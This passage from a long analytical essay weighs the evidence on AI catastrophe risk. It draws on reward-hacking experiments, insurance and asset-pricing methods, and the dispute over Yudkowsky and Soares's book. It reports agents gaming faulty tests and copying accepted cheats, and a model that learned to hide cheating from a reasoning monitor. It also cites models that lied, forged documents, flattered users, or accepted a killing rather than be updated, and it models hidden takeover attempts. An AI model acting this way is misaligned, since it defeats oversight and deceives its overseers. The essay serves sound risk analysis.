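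The test queries and the later ones came from the same source, but real attackers adapt and ordinary users find new uses for a model. Jones and colleagues think that forecasting for billions of queries would require only slightly more extrapolation on their graph. Their longest tested extrapolation was a little under a thousandfold. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold, and they haven't tested whether the formula holds that far.

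### Pricing disasters that nobody has seen

Jones and colleagues' method works only for a behaviour that someone has thought to look for. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider the behaviours that no one has thought to look for. They want to avoid what Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, which is assuming that the worst event so far is the worst possible. The name refers to the Roman poet Lucretius, who remarked that a river seems the greatest in the world to someone who has never seen a greater one.

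Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that "God alone knows". They propose moving as many as possible from the third group to the second. An agency would write a detailed story of an AI catastrophe and send it to insurance underwriters, who would estimate its probability over some period and the losses it would cause. The agency would combine these estimates with the record of real events, publish the result, and repeat the process with a new story.

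American terrorism insurance provides a precedent. A federal programme asked insurers to estimate the losses on property, interrupted business and workers' medical costs if a car bomb containing radioactive caesium exploded at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning. It specified the amount of explosive and the wind direction. No such attack has happened in any city. The programme did not ask insurers to estimate the probability of the attack, which is much harder to estimate than the losses.

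The expected yearly loss from a disaster is its yearly chance multiplied by its average cost. Suppose underwriters give an imagined disaster a yearly chance of 1 in 500 and a cost of $200 billion, for an expected loss of $400 million a year. An analyst who relies on history and counts only a quarter of this risk will estimate $100 million, which is $300 million less. Carpenter and colleagues prove that such an analyst underestimates the loss, but they measure the shortfall against the underwriters' figure. If the true chance were 1 in 50,000, the expected loss would be $4 million a year, and the analyst's estimate would be closer than the underwriters'.

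The paper acknowledges that without a real catastrophe "there is no reality check". It allows for errors in the estimated losses but assumes they average to zero. But underwriters who have all read the same frightening story could easily err in the same direction. Keeping the writers and underwriters independent, as Carpenter and colleagues recommend, should help a little.

Each detail added to a story makes its losses easier to estimate but makes that exact story less likely. One of their stories has a terrorist design a nerve agent with AI and spread it through 20 New York subway cars on a winter morning, when nobody notices the gloves and mask. Underwriters would have to price the whole range of similar attacks. Even if they priced these attacks poorly, the story could still reveal a weakness that engineers can test.

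### Is cheating by AI agents a precursor?

AI agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools, already cheat often enough for researchers to study it. One form of cheating is reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible.

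When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, labelled to show whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not fully stop the copying. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172, but 34 per cent of the agents who then saw these cheats in the record also cheated.

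This cheating counts as a step towards catastrophe only if it shares some of the causes or mechanisms that might make people lose control of AI. The table compares a possible path to catastrophe with the results.

| What losing control might involve | What Vaid found |
|---|---|
| Agents break an explicit rule | Most did after seeing an accepted cheat |
| The behaviour spreads | In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the rest |
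| It carries over to new tasks | 70% cheated again in the same conversation, against 32% without the earlier exposure, but the figures were 39% and 32% when a fresh agent took over with only notes |
| Agents resist correction | Two warnings from honest teammates cut cheating from 61 agents in 80 to 2, but 82% still cheated after a warning about a cheat that the check had accepted |
| Agents hide what they do or seek power | The experiments did not test this, and the cheats were in plain view |

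The first two rows show real similarities, but the similarity in the third is weaker than it looks. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

The motive for cheating also matters. With no cheat in view, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that statement. Many agents seem to have taken acceptance as permission. If so, they misunderstood what people wanted, which is very different from planning to escape human control. The same misunderstanding could still be dangerous in a system with more power, especially if the automatic checks approved the wrong things.

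The results also vary between models. About four-fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one, so how the models rank may depend on the set-up.

Cheating is therefore a plausible precursor to some kinds of catastrophe, but nobody can yet estimate the probability that it leads to one, as the NRC did for the Iowa storm. If four steps remain between a cheating agent and a catastrophe, and each has a 1 in 2 chance of happening after the ones before it, the probability of catastrophe is 1 in 16. If each has a 1 in 10 chance, it is 1 in 10,000. Nuclear analysts have failure records for many of the corresponding steps. For AI, guesses about the later steps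 would affect the estimate far more than Vaid's measurements of cheating. Cheating is also a poor crux, since people on both sides of the dispute could have expected it.

### Where extrapolation breaks down

Duane Arnold already had everything needed for core damage, but an AI catastrophe may require an ability that the systems producing today's small failures don't have. If a model cannot carry out a complicated attack, its elicitation probability is zero on every query, and Jones and colleagues' formula has nothing to extrapolate. Counting more cheats on programming tests would not reveal when, or whether, the ability will arrive. This is a serious gap if METR was right that the models of July 2026 were low-risk mainly because their capabilities were limited.

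Shared causes can make a large failure much more likely than it would be if the small failures were independent. The Iowa storm threatened both generators because its debris could clog both cooling-water strainers. The NRC's analysts therefore assumed that about one in eight clogging events would affect both. Suppose each strainer clogs in 1 storm out of 100. If they clogged independently, both would clog in 1 storm out of 10,000. Under the analysts' assumption, both would clog in about 1 storm out of 450.

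When developers use AI systems to check one another, reviewers that are copies of one model may all miss the same dangerous action. Testing each reviewer alone would not show whether their mistakes coincide.

Repairs can also remove the visible failures and leave the dangerous ones. Vaid describes a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning and caught it cheating. When the researchers trained the model hard against the monitor's verdicts, it kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention, so anyone counting the cheats the monitor caught would have seen an improvement.

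Even without concealment, the number of failures can fall much faster than the risk. American nuclear plants had 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). If operators had prevented the other 72, the number of precursors would have fallen by 97 per cent, but the estimated risk would have fallen by only about 35 per cent.

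### The chance to correct mistakes

A more hopeful reply is that frequent small failures let people fix problems before a large one occurs. Nuclear safety offers some support. American plants added portable pumps and generators after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, and the NRC estimated that this equipment made core damage at Duane Arnold about ten times less likely. After the Iowa storm, the NRC sent its findings to other plants and discussed them with the industry in a public webinar. The decade's total of 74 precursors was the lowest for any ten-year period since the programme began.

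However, the overall rate of precursors showed no clear trend during that decade. Failures of emergency diesel generators caused 16 precursors in its last three years, matching the highest three-year total on record, even though engineers have long known how important those generators are.

AI developers can test some corrections much faster than nuclear engineers can. In Vaid's experiments, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when one added line said that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance. Vaid suggests that systems should accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that honest agents' warnings should reach the team before the work is accepted. Researchers can test both ideas cheaply, without waiting for an accident.

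But a nuclear plant runs for decades with much the same design, while AI companies have to make each new model safe. People can also correct a failure only if they notice it and can still act. If developers are learning from small failures, later models should have fewer of them, even on tests that the developers did not use in training.

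## How economists test explanations that rest on unseen disasters

Economists sometimes explain today's prices by a disaster that investors fear but have seldom or never seen. They have less evidence to check such an explanation against than nuclear engineers, who can compare many steps of their estimates with records of failed pumps and generators. Because the explanation can seem to fit any data, other economists have looked for ways to test it.

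### Why shares have paid so much more than bills

Over the past century, American shares returned about 7 percentage points a year more than one-month government bills. Investors want some reward for risk, but in 1985 Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott showed that a standard model of cautious consumers predicts a gap of less than 1 point. Economists call the discrepancy the equity premium puzzle.

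Thomas Rietz suggested in 1988 that shareholders were demanding compensation for a possible economic disaster on the scale of the Great Depression. *Can Rare Events Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?* (Ghosh and Julliard, 2012) explains that if fewer disasters occur in the data than investors had reason to expect, shareholders collect the compensation without suffering the losses. They then look irrationally cautious, as peso traders did before 1976.

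The size of the compensation depends on how much more people value an extra dollar when they are poor. Economists describe this with a number called relative risk aversion, written here as *k*. If consumption falls by a fraction *b*, an extra dollar becomes 1/(1 − *b*)ᵏ times as valuable. With *k* at 4, a dollar is worth 16 times as much to people whose consumption has halved. Suppose a disaster has a yearly probability *p*, cuts consumption and the value of shares by the same fraction, and leaves government bills safe. Fear of it then adds roughly this much to the return on shares:

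extra yearly return = *p* × *b* × [1/(1 − *b*)ᵏ − 1]

If *p* is 1.7 per cent and *k* is 4, a disaster that cuts consumption by 29 per cent adds 1.4 percentage points, and a disaster that halves it adds almost 13. Rietz's explanation therefore depends on how often very large disasters happen, and the United States has had few of them.

### Borrowing other countries' disasters

Barro (2006) thought economists had dismissed Rietz because the disasters he assumed seemed implausibly large and frequent. To check, Barro collected falls of at least 15 per cent in output per person from 35 countries over 100 years for *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*. After he excluded five that followed the end of a war, 60 remained, which is a 1.7 per cent chance per country per year. The average fall was 29 per cent. Only one, the Great Depression, was in the United States, so an economist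 with only American data would have missed most of the evidence.

Putting Barro's 60 falls into the formula, with *k* at 4, gives an extra return of about 5.8 points, which accounts for most of the puzzle. Barro also allowed for governments partly defaulting on their bills, which lowers the figure. But about 85 per cent of those 5.8 points comes from the ten worst falls, all of which happened in the Second World War. Barro noted that one could instead count three global shocks in the century: the two world wars and the Depression. Three events are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.6 to 9 per century, so the 35 countries provide much less evidence than 35 independent cases would.

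Ghosh and Julliard also objected to the arithmetic. Output in the Netherlands fell 52 per cent between 1939 and 1945, but the usual calculation treats such a fall as if it happened in one year. They found that without this shortcut, disasters of the recorded sizes explain the premium only if one comes every 6 to 10 years, compared with every 59 years in the usual calculation.

Barro had already defended the shortcut, arguing that investors may reasonably treat the whole loss as a single risk because nobody knows, when a war starts, how long it will last or how much it will destroy. Barro and Ursua (2011), in *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters*, later extended the data to 28 countries for consumption and 40 for output, and still matched the average premium with a reasonable level of risk aversion. But they again used the full fall from peak to trough, so adding countries did not settle the disagreement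 about timing.

### Would the puzzle have appeared if the theory were true?

Ghosh and Julliard also asked how probable the observed record would be if fear of disaster explained the premium. They worked out the smallest change to the historical probabilities of good and bad years that would make the premium reasonable at a low level of risk aversion. They then generated artificial histories as long as the real one and found that an economist living through them would seldom have found a puzzle. Anyone who accepts the disaster explanation must therefore also believe that the puzzle was an unlikely accident.

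A high enough disaster rate can justify the premium, but it also makes the American record very unlikely. The United States had at most one disaster in a century. At Barro's rate of 1.7 per cent a year, a country has a 49 per cent chance of a record that good. If disasters come once every ten years on average, the chance is about 1 in 3,000.

The standard model also failed in eight other rich countries, even when Ghosh and Julliard allowed bad years to be more probable than the record suggested, which weakens the defence that America was lucky. The disaster explanation also made it harder to explain why some kinds of shares earn much more than others. Nearly all shares fall together in a general crash, so fear of a crash gives investors little reason to treat them differently. Ghosh and Julliard answered the question in their title with "Probably not", and they thought ordinary recessions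 were a more promising place to look for an explanation.

### Reading a feared crash from option prices

Even if a disaster is missing from the record, people may be paying for protection against it. Burnside, Eichenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *Do Peso Problems Explain the Returns to the Carry Trade?*, used the price of such protection to study the carry trade, in which an investor borrows in a currency with a low interest rate and lends in one with a high rate. The trade has been profitable on average, perhaps because investors want compensation for the risk of a currency crash that did not happen in the data. An investor can limit the loss from such a crash by paying for an option, which guarantees a price for the currency.

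With or without the option, the gains in quiet times have to make up for the loss in a crash, once both are adjusted for risk. This gives a way to calculate the feared loss:

loss without option = loss with option × (quiet-time gain without option / quiet-time gain with option)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the trade gains 0.4 per cent a month without the option and 0.3 per cent with it, and that the option limits the loss in a crash to 2 per cent. Without the option, the loss investors fear is then 2.7 per cent. If there is a 1 per cent chance of a crash each month, such a small loss can explain the gains only if investors value a dollar in the crash about 15 times as much as a dollar in quiet times.

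In the real figures, the two versions of the trade earned similar amounts after adjusting for risk, so Burnside and colleagues likewise concluded that investors feared a moderate loss at a time when they would badly need the money. That sounds more like a general slump than a collapse confined to currencies.

Burnside and colleagues admitted that their method can always produce some values that fit, which might leave a sceptic unconvinced. They therefore repeated the calculation for American shares, with and without options, and got a similar value for a dollar in the crash. This supports their explanation well because the share prices could have produced a very different value.

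### How much "dark matter" a model contains

Astronomers infer dark matter from the movements of stars and galaxies, without observing it directly. In 2008, the economist John Campbell called rare disasters "dark matter for economists". In *Measuring “Dark Matter” in Asset Pricing Models*, Chen, Dou and Kogan (2019) proposed a way to measure how much of it a model contains. They estimate the model's quantities first from direct evidence, such as the history of dividends or consumption, and then from that evidence together with asset prices and the model's equations. The more the second step reduces the uncertainty in the estimates, the more dark matter the model contains.

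A simple example is the formula for a share's price divided by its yearly dividend, (1 + *g*)/(*r* − *g*), where *g* is dividend growth and *r* is the return investors require. Suppose a century of dividends suggests growth of 2 per cent, with a standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) of 1 percentage point. If *r* is 5 per cent, the formula gives a price of 34 times the dividend. Someone who knows that ratio with a standard error of 1 can use the formula to estimate growth with a standard error of less than a tenth of a percentage point. Getting the same precision from dividends alone would take nearly 14,000 years of data.

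The extra precision depends on *r* being correct. If investors require 6 per cent, a ratio of 34 implies growth of 3 per cent instead of 2, and the century of dividend data is too noisy to reveal the mistake. Chen and colleagues prove that as dark matter increases without limit, even the best test loses its power to detect that a model is wrong.

Economists who build rare-disaster models find it hard to estimate the frequency and size of disasters from economic history, so they get much of their information from asset prices. Chen and colleagues found that versions of the same model can fit past data about equally well but differ greatly in how easily evidence could refute them. In simulations, the versions with the most "dark matter", meaning reliance on assumptions that are hard to check directly, fitted the original data well and new data poorly. In versions where the probability of disaster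 varies over time, the assumption about how long each change lasts was a greater weakness than the assumptions about the size or average frequency of disasters.

A large amount of dark matter doesn't show that a model is wrong, because using prices does improve the estimates if the model is right. The measure also can't rank models with different equations, because adding adjustable quantities to a model can lower its score. Chen and colleagues suggest that it is safer to estimate what one can from direct evidence first, then use prices to fit the rest. Barro had done something similar by taking the disaster rate from historical output instead of choosing whatever rate explained the premium.

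### A bubble or a reasonable fear

Researchers can also misread prices when they don't know what investors were worried about. Obstfeld credits Robert Flood and Peter Garber with noticing that a speculative bubble and a reasonable fear of change can look identical in the data. In Obstfeld's example, the public expects the money supply to jump on a known date unless some event prevents it. The price of foreign currency rises faster and faster as the date approaches, then falls back if the event happens. A researcher who doesn't know about the possible jump would see a bubble bursting, even though the traders were acting sensibly.

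Shares in AI companies present the same difficulty. *Humanity in the Age of AI*, the sceptical 2025 paper, says that a financial bubble has amplified the existential risk thesis. Share prices alone can't show that there is a bubble. A crash wouldn't show it either, because prices can also crash when investors lose a reasonable hope of enormous profits.

### Trying the tests on AI

Barro's method can't be used for extinction, because there are no other human civilisations to add to the sample. Researchers could pool smaller AI disasters across countries or companies. But many countries and companies use the same few models, so one flaw could harm them all at once, much as one war produced Barro's ten worst cases.

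Burnside and colleagues' method fails for extinction too, since an option can't compensate a dead buyer. It could work for disasters that leave insurers in business. If insurers sold cover against AI-enabled cyberattacks with different payout limits, the differences in price would show how large a loss they feared.

Ghosh and Julliard ask how probable the record would be if the theory were true, and that question is much easier to ask about AI. The record should include accidents, tests and failed attempts as well as the lack of a catastrophe. Suppose a theory holds that current systems are trying to seize power, and implies a 90 per cent chance that a serious attempt would have become public by now. If none had, the theory's odds against a rival that predicted none would fall to a tenth of what they were. The same record would barely lower the odds of a theory that places the danger in future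 systems.

Nobody can calculate dark matter for AI forecasts as Chen and colleagues do, because forecasters seldom write down equations that connect the risk to data. A rough version is still possible. Suppose a forecaster gets a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe by multiplying an 80 per cent chance of very capable AI by a 50 per cent chance that it has dangerous goals and a 50 per cent chance that people then fail to stop it. If direct evidence would allow each of the last two figures to be anywhere from 5 to 90 per cent, the chance of catastrophe could be anywhere from 0.2 to 65 per cent. The forecaster relies mostly on theory to narrow that range to 20 per cent. A sceptic who arrives at 0.2 per cent from the same evidence relies on theory just as heavily.

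### What interest rates imply

Bonds offer some evidence about whether people expect extinction, because lenders care whether they will be alive to be repaid. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, consider two extreme outcomes, extinction and economic growth above 30 per cent a year. If people expect either one, they have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher real interest rates (rates after inflation). Shares are harder to interpret, because extinction would make them worthless while fast growth might raise their value.

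Suppose the real interest rate would be 2 per cent a year without any danger, and investors come to believe there is a 50 per cent chance of extinction by the end of 2030. A payment due after that date is then worth half as much to them. The yearly return would have to rise to about 17 per cent on a five-year bond and 4.4 per cent on a 30-year bond. In March 2026 Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75 per cent, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). Five-year rates have been nowhere near 17 per cent. Bond investors as a group clearly don't put the chance of extinction anywhere near Jurkovic's 50 per cent.

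Hubinger's minimum of 10 per cent in a decade is much harder to rule out, because it would add only about one percentage point to interest rates, which move by that much for many other reasons. In their original forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that low long-term rates mean either that transformative AI is unlikely for decades or that markets are badly wrong. That is a fair challenge to anyone highly confident that extreme change is coming soon, but a 10 per cent forecast can be consistent with ordinary interest rates without either of those claims being true.

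Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?", studied the real interest rate that should prevail once temporary shocks have passed. Many estimates put this rate about one percentage point higher than in 2020. If fear of AI or hope for it had caused the increase, the rate should have risen when AI news arrived. But across the three-day windows around major model releases, each of four estimates of the rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of the rise, and the rest remains unexplained.

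Andrews and Farboodi (2026) had already found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that yields on US government bonds fell around 30 AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. The average fall was more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and lasted for weeks. It was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. The statistical evidence is fairly strong for the 15 trading days on either side of a release and weaker for 30. Christensen and Rudebusch used the same release dates, so their result does not independently confirm this one.

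One possible explanation is that investors became less afraid of extinction. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, each release would have had to lower investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, or 2.9 points over all 30 releases. An extreme outcome means either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. Investors would therefore have had to start with an estimate of at least 2.9 per cent a year, and evidence of faster AI progress would have had to make them think an extreme outcome less likely. Andrews and Farboodi also consider these changes surprisingly large.

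They checked this by comparing ordinary government bonds with inflation-protected ones that mature on the same day. Both would be worthless after extinction, so if the chance of extinction before that day rises from zero to 10 per cent, both prices fall by a tenth and the ratio between them stays the same. The ratio for long-term bonds changed around the releases, so a change in the fear of extinction can't be the whole explanation.

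Economists have proposed several other explanations for falling yields. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, question whether the fall means that investors expect slower growth. They think AI could make government bonds safer by improving the government's finances, although Andrews and Farboodi saw no clear matching change in the cost of insurance against a US default. Ricardo Caballero suggests that AI enriches wealthy people, who save much of what they gain, which pushes rates down. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of models that companies kept private but rose around releases of models that anyone could download.

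Theorists can explain either a rise or a fall in interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) models households competing for wealth before AI arrives and finds that rates could rise well before any breakthrough. In a 2026 paper that Andrews and Farboodi discuss, Maresca shows how AI could lower rates by moving wealth towards people who own risky assets. Because theory allows for both outcomes, a small change in bond yields is poor evidence about what investors fear.

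### When fears cancel out

The kind of catastrophe also matters. If a disaster would leave people alive but poor, and safe bonds would still pay out, those bonds become more attractive and their interest rates fall. The table shows the approximate effects in a simple model with *k* = 2.

| What investors come to expect | Change in the safe real interest rate |
|---|---|
| Growth one percentage point faster each year | Up 2 points |
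| A 1% yearly chance of extinction | Up 1 point |
| A 1% yearly chance that consumption halves while safe bonds still pay | Down 3 points |

Investors could therefore believe there is a 3 per cent yearly chance of extinction and a 1 per cent yearly chance of a disaster that halves consumption, and the interest rate would look the same as if they expected neither. Claims about AI catastrophe cover mass death and loss of control as well as extinction, so a normal interest rate can't show that investors reject all of them.

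Markets might also barely respond to extinction risk. A trader who expects the world to end can borrow and spend, but this brings earlier enjoyment, not the growing wealth needed to move prices. Other traders may plan only for futures in which they survive, because money is useless to them otherwise.

A trader who fears a disaster can profit if other people become frightened before it happens. Suppose the trader bets against a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years. If the real rate then rises from 2.75 to 4.75 per cent, the bond loses about 44 per cent of its value, and the trader can collect while markets still work. But even a trader who is certain that AI will kill everyone without warning has no reason to make this bet.

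## When a catastrophe claim cannot be proved wrong

No market price could show that a trader who expects AI to kill everyone without warning is wrong. Critics similarly complain that people who make catastrophe claims of any kind can say the danger still lies ahead, whatever happens short of extinction.

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. The forum entry *Falsifiability* gives the usual example, "All swans are white", which a single black swan would refute. One sighting would prove the claim "There is a black swan somewhere", but years of searching without finding one would not refute it, because the searchers may have looked in the wrong places.

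No number of years without a catastrophe can disprove the claim that "AI will one day kill everyone," just as no number of white swans can disprove the claim that a black swan exists somewhere. Adding a deadline makes the claim refutable, unless the claim is stated as a probability, which no single outcome can disprove. Evidence can still weaken the case for such a forecast, so it makes more sense to ask whether anything people could observe would count against a claim than whether it would disprove the claim outright.

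### Untestable, not yet testable, or always adjusted

Some claims are untestable in principle because they rule out nothing we could observe. An example is the claim that today's AI systems are plotting against humanity so skilfully that no test, leak or later event will ever reveal it.

Other claims cannot be tested yet. For example, no one can test a forecast of what AI will do once it can defeat every human defence, because no such AI exists.

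People can also make a testable claim impossible to refute by adjusting it after every result. Popper complained about psychologists whose theories could explain equally well why one man drowns a child and another dies trying to save one. The fault here lies in how people use the claim, so an outsider can detect it only by comparing what they said before a result with what they said after it.

Supporters of a catastrophe claim can fairly reply "It has not happened yet" when the conditions for testing the claim don't exist, but they are evading the test if those conditions were met and they then changed them. Before the decisive event, the reply can sound the same in both cases.

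### The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cannot be proved wrong. The book's thesis, quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The three critics run Mechanize, a company that builds tools for training AI. Their financial interest is a reason to check their argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

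The critics ask for evidence for the theory behind the forecast. They say it would be unreasonable to demand an existing hostile superintelligence. But the theory is about training methods that companies already use, so it should predict something about the models those methods have produced. If it makes predictions only about future superintelligence, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable". In the chapter that makes the main argument, they found a fictional dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens, more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, and almost no empirical research.

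Barnett and his co-authors also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of explaining away all contrary evidence. Millions of people use AI every day, in situations its developers never trained it for, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that when a model has been trained to seem friendly, its friendly behaviour reveals little about its motives. The critics compare this to suspecting a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

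The cookie comparison is only partly fair, because the colleague, unlike an AI, has not been repeatedly trained to look generous. The book's theory also probably does not predict visible plotting by today's systems, since an AI too weak to win would have little reason to reveal its intentions.

A more serious accusation is that Yudkowsky and Soares neither expected language models nor predicted that systems this capable would be easy to make friendly, and then said that their theory had always been compatible with both. Dated texts from before the book could settle this, but the essay quotes none. One forum user took predictions from MIRI's first blog post, published in 2007, such as that an AI could earn money, be charismatic and work over the internet without a body. These predictions look accurate today, but they all describe what an AI *can* do, so a model that failed to do one of these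 things would not have proved the prediction wrong.

### Alien drives or human ones

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* summarises the theory in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. According to the theory, training rewards behaviour, and the AI ends up with a mix of strange drives that happened to produce the rewarded behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. Human drives matched that target well in prehistoric conditions but stopped matching it when conditions changed. For example, humans invented birth control.

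On this theory, an AI that truly wants to help and an AI whose odd drives merely coincide with helpfulness would behave the same way in ordinary conversation. The book's online supplement therefore looks at unusual cases. Its page *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* lists six:

- An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, faked legal documents and tried to write self-spreading malware.
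- In a scenario that Anthropic staged, nine out of ten models showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to kill a person rather than accept an update.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tasks. One user reported that it apologised when caught and then cheated again in places that were harder to spot.
- The chatbot Grok made antisemitic statements and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
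- Chatbots fed some users' delusions, in cases that ended in psychosis or suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the most weight to cases of chatbots encouraging delusions. A chatbot asked about this in the abstract will say that it is harmful, but may then do it anyway. They take this as early evidence that an AI can know what friendly behaviour is without being motivated by it, although they allow that the model may just fail to apply that knowledge six hours into a conversation.

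Barnett and his co-authors reply that all six behaviours, including Hitler's, are distinctly human. They conclude that the list supports a theory of human drives, and add that such behaviour is rare.

The list doesn't give much support to either reading. Developers train these models on vast amounts of human writing, so a model with alien drives would probably still lie, flatter and cheat in ways that look human. If both theories make human-looking misbehaviour likely, observing it gives a likelihood ratio near 1. The supplement has stranger examples, such as conversations between models that turn into gibberish, and a Claude model that walled Minecraft players into a small box to protect them. These fit the alien theory somewhat better, but it is hard to say how many oddities we should expect if the drives are human.

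A reader of the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the whole dispute was a distraction, because a single superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too. Barnett and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, arguing that anyone who accepts superintelligent humans, as Yudkowsky and Soares seem to in favouring making people more intelligent, should also accept AIs that are morally similar to them. But the reader has a point, because having a few enhanced people among many equals is a different situation from having one system with no equal.

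The six cases are better evidence against a third view, that it is easy to make AIs nice, which the supplement attributes to AI companies. How much better they are depends on figures like these, which are invented.

| What people observe | Chance if the AI has strange drives | Chance if it is reliably helpful | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly in ordinary conversation | 99% | 99% | 1 |
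| Serious misbehaviour in unusual tests | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| No serious misbehaviour in those tests | 40% | 80% | 0.5 |

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that ordinary friendliness is weak evidence, because developers train for it and a safe or a dangerous AI would show it. They can also, without contradiction, treat misbehaviour in unusual tests as stronger evidence, but then they have to count good behaviour in the same tests against their theory. One forum user, sympathetic to the critics, was "pretty sure" that they would hold the same view even if none of the six cases had occurred. If so, the cases can't be among their reasons for holding it.

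### One try or many

The other half of the book's argument explains why a good record may not last. It holds that AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction until a certain point, after which an AI that tried to kill everyone would succeed. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, another page of the supplement, concludes that engineers get what the book calls "one try" at aligning a superintelligence, without ever having tested their methods thoroughly in the conditions that matter.

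Barnett and his co-authors see no reason to expect such a sharp line. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool but far too weak to take over the world. They say AI will pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can notice problems and fix them. They also say developers made language models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, watching what went wrong and patching it. A reviewer named Collier, quoted in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, likewise argued that continuous progress, even if fast, means "more than one shot at the goal".

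In the discussion under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a defender of the book answers that however smoothly AI improves, lessons from failures that people survive still have to carry over to a situation in which failure kills them. The same discussion includes a comparison from the supplement, in which you test whether your colleague Bob would make a safe dictator by making him mock dictator of a town. The test is poor because the townspeople can still beat him up, and he knows it. Another participant offered the more optimistic comparison that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Both comparisons describe things that happen, but neither shows which one AI will resemble.

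An alignment researcher in the discussion thought that dangerous tendencies would show themselves early. The researcher expected a long series of models, each with more responsibility than the last, which would all have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. If ten successive models had a hidden plan and people had a 20 per cent chance of exposing it in each, the chance of missing it every time would be about 11 per cent. The true figure would probably be higher, since models trained in similar ways may hide things in similar ways.

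The chance of seeing a failed attempt also depends on when a system would act. If it tried to take over as soon as it had a 10 per cent chance of success, people would see a failed attempt nine times out of ten. If it waited for a 95 per cent chance, they would see a failed attempt only one time in 20. A defender of the book conceded that a weaker system might gamble early because stronger rivals might be coming.

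In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "Maybe", and say that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. They do rule out warnings from a superintelligence itself. They expect any earlier disaster to come from a much weaker system, and people may draw the wrong lesson from it. Their uncertainty is reasonable, but it means the thesis fits both years with alarming accidents and years without them.

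### Should certainty about the end bring other predictions?

In an earlier forum exchange, a critic said that MIRI seemed to put the chance of doom above 99 per cent, based on a deep understanding of intelligence, but made no unusual predictions about anything that would happen before it. The critic called this "an absolutely immense red flag". An astronomer who is sure that an asteroid will hit the Earth can say where in the sky to look for it beforehand. The astronomer need not know the asteroid's colour, but it would be very odd to forecast an impact without predicting any of the asteroid's earlier positions.

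Barnett reported in another thread that Yudkowsky's answer is that endpoints can be easier to predict than the steps towards them. Other forum users gave examples. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute has about a one in a billion billion chance of lasting an hour, though nobody can say in which minute it will decay. A strong chess program will beat any human player, even though nobody can predict each of its moves.

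These examples show that the pattern exists and what it requires. Physicists know the half-life because they have watched huge numbers of similar atoms decay, and chess players know the program's strength from thousands of games. Barnett objected that the chess comparison assumes a two-player contest that only one side can win, and an AI that wants to win it. Even forecasts of the climate in 2100, another of the examples, normally come with forecasts for 2040 and 2070 that people can check before then.

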